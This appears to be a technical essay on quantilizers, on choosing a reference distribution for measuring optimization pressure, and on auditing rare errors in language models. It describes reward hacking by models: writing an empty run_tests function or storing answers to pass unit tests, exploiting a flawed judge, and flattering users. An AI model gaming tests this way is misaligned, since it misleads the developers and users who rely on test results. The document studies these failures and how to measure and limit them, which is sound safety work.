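The quantilizer proof requires the base's expected cost to be low, but it doesn't depend on how the base was produced. An imitator that was never trained on the proxy can still have a high expected cost because it imitates badly, or an infinite one because its rare errors are heavy-tailed. Training with a careful reviewer, or even on the proxy itself, can lower the expected cost, as earlier examples showed. Leaving the base untrained on the proxy therefore doesn't guarantee safety, and only removes one common cause of errors that the proxy rewards.

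Checking the cost directly is difficult because an automated judge can have a low average error on samples from the base and still misjudge rare bad outputs. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a base that gives bad outputs with a small probability and a judge that wrongly scores them above good ones. Suppose bad outputs make up 0.1% of the base, their true reward is one point below that of good outputs, and the judge scores them one point above. The judge's mean squared error on samples from the base is only 0.004, but reinforcement learning against its scores with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1 would make 96% of the outputs bad.

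If there are 100 equally likely bad outputs, experts who labelled 70,000 ordinary samples would still miss about half of them. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead choose samples that could become likely after training on any reward reasonably close to the judge's. Under their assumptions, labelling about 1,500 of these samples finds all 100 bad outputs with 95% probability. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery of users, correcting the judge with the targeted samples reduced exploitation, but using ordinary base samples did not. The method depends on the true reward being close to the judge's, which the researchers acknowledge developers usually can't verify.

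## Which reference distribution to report against

A quantilizer's operators need a distribution they trust, an estimate of its average cost, and a limit on the expected cost they will accept. The last two determine q. Dividing an average cost of 0.001 by a limit of 0.01 gives q = 0.1. If the average cost is 0.05, no value of q meets that limit, because even outputs drawn without selection exceed it on average. The theory doesn't include a method for finding a trusted distribution. A language model has at least five candidates, and the same system can look lightly or heavily optimized depending on which one its developers measure from.

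### Five places to start counting

| Reference | Earlier selection it hides | Irrelevant change it counts | Can developers compute its probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current checkpoint | All training on the score | None | Yes |
| Demonstration-trained model | Filtering of the demonstrations and earlier data | Tone, length and format learned afterwards | Yes, if they kept the checkpoint |
| Pretrained model | Filtering of the pretraining data | Learning to answer questions in a chat format | Yes, if they kept the checkpoint |
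| Human behaviour | Any influence of the score on people | Every difference between the model's style and people's | No, they can only collect samples |
| Uniform distribution over texts | None | Spelling, grammar and language itself | Yes, by counting |

The two guarantees apply directly only to the current checkpoint, because the candidates are sampled from it. It is also the easiest reference to use, since the best-of-n bound depends only on n. But a developer who measures optimization from the current checkpoint resets the measurement to zero after every round of training on the score.

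Most developers who train on human preferences use the demonstration-trained model as the reference. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* contrasts this with classical PPO, where the reference is usually the policy from the previous update. The demonstration-trained model works as a reference when training on demonstrations comes first, but it doesn't always. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. For the largest, the team trained five specialist models by reinforcement learning, merged them, and then trained the merged model on demonstrations. In the last phase they replayed only the correct demonstrations. A KL divergence measured from this checkpoint would leave out the effects of both the reinforcement learning and the filtering.

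Measuring divergence from the pretrained model captures more of the training history, but also many changes unrelated to the score. A pretrained model continues documents, so it may follow a question with more questions. Suppose each token of a 300-token reply is on average 0.2 nats more likely under the finished model, only because that model has learned to answer and then stop. The total is 60 nats, which makes the 1.40 nats from best-of-10 hard to notice. Putting a few sample answers in the pretrained model's prompt brings its distribution closer to the finished model's, but the samples then become part of the reference.

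Ordinary human behaviour is the reference distribution that best matches the quantilizer's premise. However, nobody can compute the probability that a person would write a particular 300-word answer, and a model trained to imitate people may do things they never do. Researchers can still compare how often people and models do a particular thing. If professional programmers submit a function with stored answers once in 10,000 tasks and a model does so once in 20, the model does it 500 times as often. If the programmers' pay depends on passing the tests, this comparison understates the tests' effect.

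A uniform distribution contains no hidden selection. A sampler's KL divergence from it is the log of the number of possible texts minus the sampler's entropy. The larger K2-Horizon models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, so the log of the number of possible 100-token texts is 1,243 nats. A model with an average entropy of 1 nat per token has a divergence of 1,143 nats, mostly because it writes recognizable language. The divergence depends only on entropy, so it is the same for a sampler of correct programs and a sampler of wrong ones with equal entropy.

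The best reference for reporting optimization pressure is usually the last checkpoint saved before the score, or any score with the same flaws, influenced training. Measuring from a later checkpoint misses some of the pressure, and measuring from an earlier one also counts unrelated changes. So the choice depends on the score. If a company trains a model's chat replies with a reward model and then trains its coding with unit tests, the checkpoint between the two stages is a good reference for the tests but a poor one for the reward model, which has already influenced it.

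### Scored text in the pretraining data

This rule assumes that some checkpoint precedes the score. Even the pretrained model may not meet this condition, because recent pretraining data contains a lot of text written by other models, some of it selected using a score.

*FineInstructions* (2026) gives the clearest example. Its researchers turned documents into questions and answers, had a judge model rate each pair from 1 to 5, and kept those that scored at least 4. They then trained models from scratch on such pairs. If a developer later ranked one of these models' answers with the same judge, the only checkpoint not already influenced by the judge's scores would be the random initial weights.

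About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's pretraining tokens are synthetic, and many came from two finished reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. For one set of 44 billion tokens, the team kept only responses that passed automatic checks of every requirement in the prompt, such as a word limit. For another 38 billion tokens of tutoring dialogues, it kept only those where the model playing the teacher accepted the student's answer. These sets are small next to the 22 trillion tokens that four of the models trained on. The team left most of the synthetic data unverified because a solution with a wrong answer can still contain thousands of tokens of valid reasoning.

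Other developers use synthetic text on a similar scale. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text. Ettinger and colleagues found that a midtraining mix with instructions and reasoning traces beat one without them on every measure of base performance, so developers have a good reason to keep adding such data.

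They also collect AI text unintentionally. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that the estimated probability of AI-generated text in two pretraining corpora was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then rose sharply.

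This evidence doesn't show that a particular developer's score has already shaped a particular pretrained model. A web page written by a chatbot may reflect habits that the chatbot's reward model rewarded, but those habits matter here only if the new score rewards them too. A model trained on text from before late 2022 would be a cleaner reference, though it would probably be weaker and differ from the current system in many irrelevant ways. Recording which filters and judges selected the training data is more practical.

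### Quantiles, bits and density ratios

Developers can also express optimization pressure as the selected output's quantile under the original reference. They can estimate this quantile with only the score and samples from that reference. If three of 10,000 samples score higher than the selected output, its quantile is about 0.9997.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a related measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It starts from the probability of doing at least this well without optimization, and takes the base-2 log of one over that probability. An outcome with a probability of 1/4 therefore has 2 bits of optimization, and a one-in-a-million outcome has about 20. If scores don't tie, best-of-n averages

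(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / ln 2 bits.

A single unselected draw averages 1.44 bits, so the measure doesn't start at zero.

The next table applies four measures to best-of-10 from a trained base that is itself equivalent to best-of-1,000.

| Measure | Counted from the trained base | Counted from the original reference |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 1.40 | 8.21 |
| Average quantile | 0.909 | 0.9999 |
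| Average bits of optimization | 4.2 | 14.1 |
| Largest density ratio | 10 | 10,000 |

Yudkowsky described the baseline as the "unoptimized probabilities" and noticed that people often assume a different one. A solution that is obvious to a person doesn't seem impressive, although a chimpanzee might never find it. People can count the chess computer Deep Blue as a single act of optimization by its programmers, or count a new act in every game it plays. A model trained on a set of tests presents the same choice of baseline, because passing them is unsurprising for that model but may have been very unlikely before training.

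*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later forum post, explicitly includes the default distribution in its definition. One reader objected that if you know how a system works, its results no longer surprise you, so it would stop counting as an optimizer. Another replied that the measure is how surprising the results would be if no optimizer were present. That reply is also a good argument for an untrained reference. A third reader considered finding the right default "the entire problem", since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert.

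The post also describes attempts to account for how much better one outcome is than another. One version measured each outcome's utility relative to the worst possible outcome, so adding a disaster with zero probability could make the result arbitrarily low. Measures that use only the order of outcomes avoid this problem.

Quantiles and bits ignore changes that don't affect the score, such as a friendlier tone. Unfortunately, they also ignore a shift from correct outputs to errors with the same score. KL divergence includes both kinds of change, and developers can split it into two parts:

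KL over outputs = KL over scores + average KL among outputs with the same score.

The first part measures how far the scores have moved. The second part includes harmless changes in style, but also any shift from correct programs to stored answers that pass the same tests, so developers can't simply discard it.

The largest density ratio bounds expected cost directly, but it is often too large to be useful for long texts. Suppose training makes a model certain to make 100 small choices of style, each of which it used to make half the time. Some texts then become 2^100 (about 10^30) times as likely. Sampling also can't reliably find the largest ratio, because the text that has it may be very rare. It is easier to measure how much more often the model makes a particular kind of error than the original reference did.

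### Reward hacking relative to a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate positively with true reward under that policy, and optimizing the proxy counts as hacking if true reward falls below the base policy's level. In their traffic simulation, cars trained to maximize average speed blocked a highway's on-ramps, so highway traffic moved faster but drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block on-ramps this way, so the behavior has almost no effect on a correlation measured from human driving.

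Their main theorem limits the damage from such behaviour. To see why it holds, measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and split the proxy into r times the true reward plus a remainder. The remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise its average by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²), where χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the base. Any further gain in the proxy must come from true reward, so

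true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r.

For single replies, the earlier chi-squared formula for best-of-n applies. At n = 10, χ² is 4.26, and the average proxy score rises by 1.54 standard deviations if scores are normally distributed. If the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.9, the theorem then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.71 standard deviations. At n = 1,000, the proxy gain is 3.24 standard deviations but χ² is 499, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the correlation exceeds about 0.989.

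When one action affects later ones, the theorem compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. Comparing only their choices within each state can miss serious harm. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy stayed close to the base policy at every step, giving slightly less insulin, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

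Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in this simulation. The base policy had a true reward of −72,600, and training on the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599,000. A KL penalty on actions gave −73,400, slightly worse than the base. A chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions gave −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. In a language-model experiment, the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. The figures for each penalty use the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer usually can't measure.

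The definition gives a different result if the base policy has already been trained on the proxy. Suppose the proxy is whether a program passes a set of tests, and the true reward is whether the program is correct.

| | Original reference | Trained base | Best-of-10 from the trained base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 30% | 19% | 19.2% |
| Programs with stored answers | 0.1% | 80% | 80.8% |
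| Programs that fail the tests | 69.9% | 1% | almost 0% |

The training is reward hacking when measured against the original base, because the share of correct programs fell from 30% to 19%. Best-of-10 is not reward hacking when measured against the trained base, because it raised that share by 0.2 percentage points. The theorem still holds there and guarantees a rise of about 0.1 points. The correlation between the tests and correctness does show a problem, because it falls from 0.998 under the original base to 0.05 under the trained one. But it is still positive, so the tests still count as a proxy.

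The approach of Laidlaw and colleagues suggests choosing a reference distribution on which somebody has checked the proxy. They argue that a reward model that generalizes well should correlate with true reward on outputs like those it was trained on, which often come from the demonstration-trained model. If developers train a new reward model on a later policy's answers, that policy may be a reasonable reference for the new reward model. Divergence measured from that policy would still leave out any optimization already done with the old reward model.

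### Auditing the trained base instead

Developers could argue that a model's history doesn't matter if they measure its errors directly, since the quantilizer bound depends on the base only through its expected cost.

Suppose reviewers check N independent samples and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^N, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 3/N, which is known as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with a classic discussion of such cases, in which they warned that seeing no events doesn't mean there is no risk.

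A q-quantilizer can multiply the base's error rate by up to 1/q, so its upper limit is 3/(qN). With N = 3,000 and q = 0.01, the limit is 0.1% for the base and 10% for the quantilizer. Lowering the quantilizer's limit to 0.1% would take 300,000 error-free samples from the base. Reviewers could instead check 3,000 of the quantilizer's own outputs, which would give a limit of 0.1% if they found no errors. Each output would take at least 100 draws from the base, and reviewers would have to repeat the audit whenever the model, the score or q changed.

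The number of tests needed rises quickly as harms become rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) assumes that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. If an unsafe model would cause harm once in 100 tests, 915 clean tests are enough to justify release. The number rises to 9,204 for harm once in 1,000 tests and 92,097 for once in 10,000, which the paper describes as beyond existing practice.

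Released models also receive far more queries than testers can try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes measuring the small probability that each test query produces a harmful output, then using these probabilities to forecast the largest one among the queries after release. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instead puts an upper bound on the total probability of failure types that testers haven't yet seen, and the bound stays valid no matter when testing stops. The researchers evaluated it by repeatedly drawing 3,000 sessions from 4,961 whose failure types they already knew. These methods make better use of test results, but later selection can still make the remaining failures more common.

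Rare catastrophes are a particular problem because an audit bounds how often errors occur but not how much they cost. Suppose one in 100,000 outputs from the base causes a catastrophe with a cost of 1 million. An audit of 3,000 samples would miss it 97% of the time. The base's expected cost is 10 per output, and a 0.01-quantilizer could raise it to 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that this quantilizer causes a catastrophe at most once in a million outputs, reviewers would have to check 300 million samples from the base and find no catastrophes.

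Audits also fail if the reviewers miss the same errors as the proxy. Suppose 10% of an untrained model's outputs are wrong, and the reviewers and the proxy catch the same 90% of these errors. Training removes the errors that the proxy catches and doubles the others, from 1% of outputs to 2%. The reviewers then find no errors in 3,000 samples. If they assume they still catch 90% of errors, they will report an upper limit of 0.11% on the error rate, although the true rate is 2%.

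A second check helps only if it fails in different cases from the first. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a similar result for systems that fail only when every component fails. If the components' failures can depend on each other in any way, testing them separately gives no better guarantee than testing the whole system.

Comparison with an earlier model can help reviewers find errors they would otherwise overlook. If the original reference model never writes its own testing function but the trained model writes one in half its programs, the change is worth investigating even if every program looks correct.

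### The cost of anchoring to an earlier model

Developers can also use the earlier model during training, by penalizing KL divergence from it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* by training Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems with a flawed grader. The grader gives full marks if a function called run_tests finishes without an error, but the model can write this function itself, so an empty version earns the same reward as a correct solution. The researchers measured true accuracy with a separate set of tests.

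| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning without a penalty | 45.4% ± 6.3 | 49.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% ± 1.8 | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a persona penalty | 44.2% ± 3.8 | 0.2% |

The ordinary penalty prevented the hacking, but the model gained only 2.7 percentage points with it, compared with 7.4 without it. The 4.7-point difference is within the spread of the unpenalized runs, so its size is uncertain. But the model with the ordinary penalty was less accurate than the unpenalized one under all four system prompts the researchers tried.

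The persona penalty measures KL divergence from the same starting model, but only on replies generated without a system prompt. Reinforcement learning used a programming prompt, so the penalty constrained the model less there. This kept most of the accuracy gain and almost eliminated the hacking. How much accuracy is lost by anchoring therefore depends on where developers apply the penalty as well as on which reference model they choose.

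Qwen3-4B is a suitable original reference here because the researchers had not yet trained it with the flawed grader. It had already been trained in other ways, since it refused the harmful requests in their tests. Anchoring to a model that has only been pretrained could have a larger downside, because the penalty would also discourage the model from learning to answer questions. Developers who decide that a penalty has too many drawbacks can still report the divergence.

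### An example report

Suppose a company offers an assistant that writes scripts for converting data files. The model was trained first on scripts that people wrote, then with a reward model to give friendly explanations, and finally by reinforcement learning on 20 unit tests. The score is whether a script passes all 20. For each request, the assistant writes ten scripts and returns one at random from those that pass. An error is a script that passes all the tests but corrupts the user's data.

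The original reference is the checkpoint after training on explanations, because the tests had not yet affected the model. Reviewers checked 3,000 scripts from each source.

| | Original reference | Trained base | Returned scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all 20 tests | 2% | 70% | almost 100% |
| Errors found in 3,000 scripts | 3 (0.1%) | 240 (8%) | 343 (11.4%) |
| Scripts that delete the user's files | 0 | 0 | 0 |

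A misleading report could state that best-of-10 makes errors at most ten times as likely, and that the model's original error rate was 0.1%. Both statements are true, but a reader would probably conclude that at most 1% of returned scripts contain errors. The factor of ten applies to the trained base's rate of 8%, which gives a limit of 80%. An honest report would include the following:

- **Score and training history.** The company used the same 20 tests for reinforcement learning and for selecting scripts. It did not use them to filter the demonstrations. The pretraining data includes synthetic programs, and the company doesn't know what tests their creators used to filter them.
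- **Distance from each reference.** The returned scripts are 0.36 nats from the trained base and about 39 nats from the original reference. Passing the tests more often accounts for 3.9 of the 39 nats. The rest comes from changes among scripts with the same test result, including both harmless changes in style and a higher share of errors among passing scripts, which rose from 5% to 11.4%.
- **Bits of optimization.** A script that passes has 5.6 bits counted from the original reference and 0.5 bits counted from the trained base.
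- **Measured errors.** About 11.4% of returned scripts corrupt data, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.3% to 12.6%.
- **Quality of the audit.** Reviewers ran the scripts on real files and did not use the 20 tests. They found 45 of 50 errors that the company had planted, but errors that became common through training may be harder to spot.
- **Rare harms.** No returned script in the sample deleted a user's files. Even if reviewers would notice every deletion, the 95% upper limit is one in 1,000. If customers run a million scripts a month, the audit can't rule out several hundred deletions a month.
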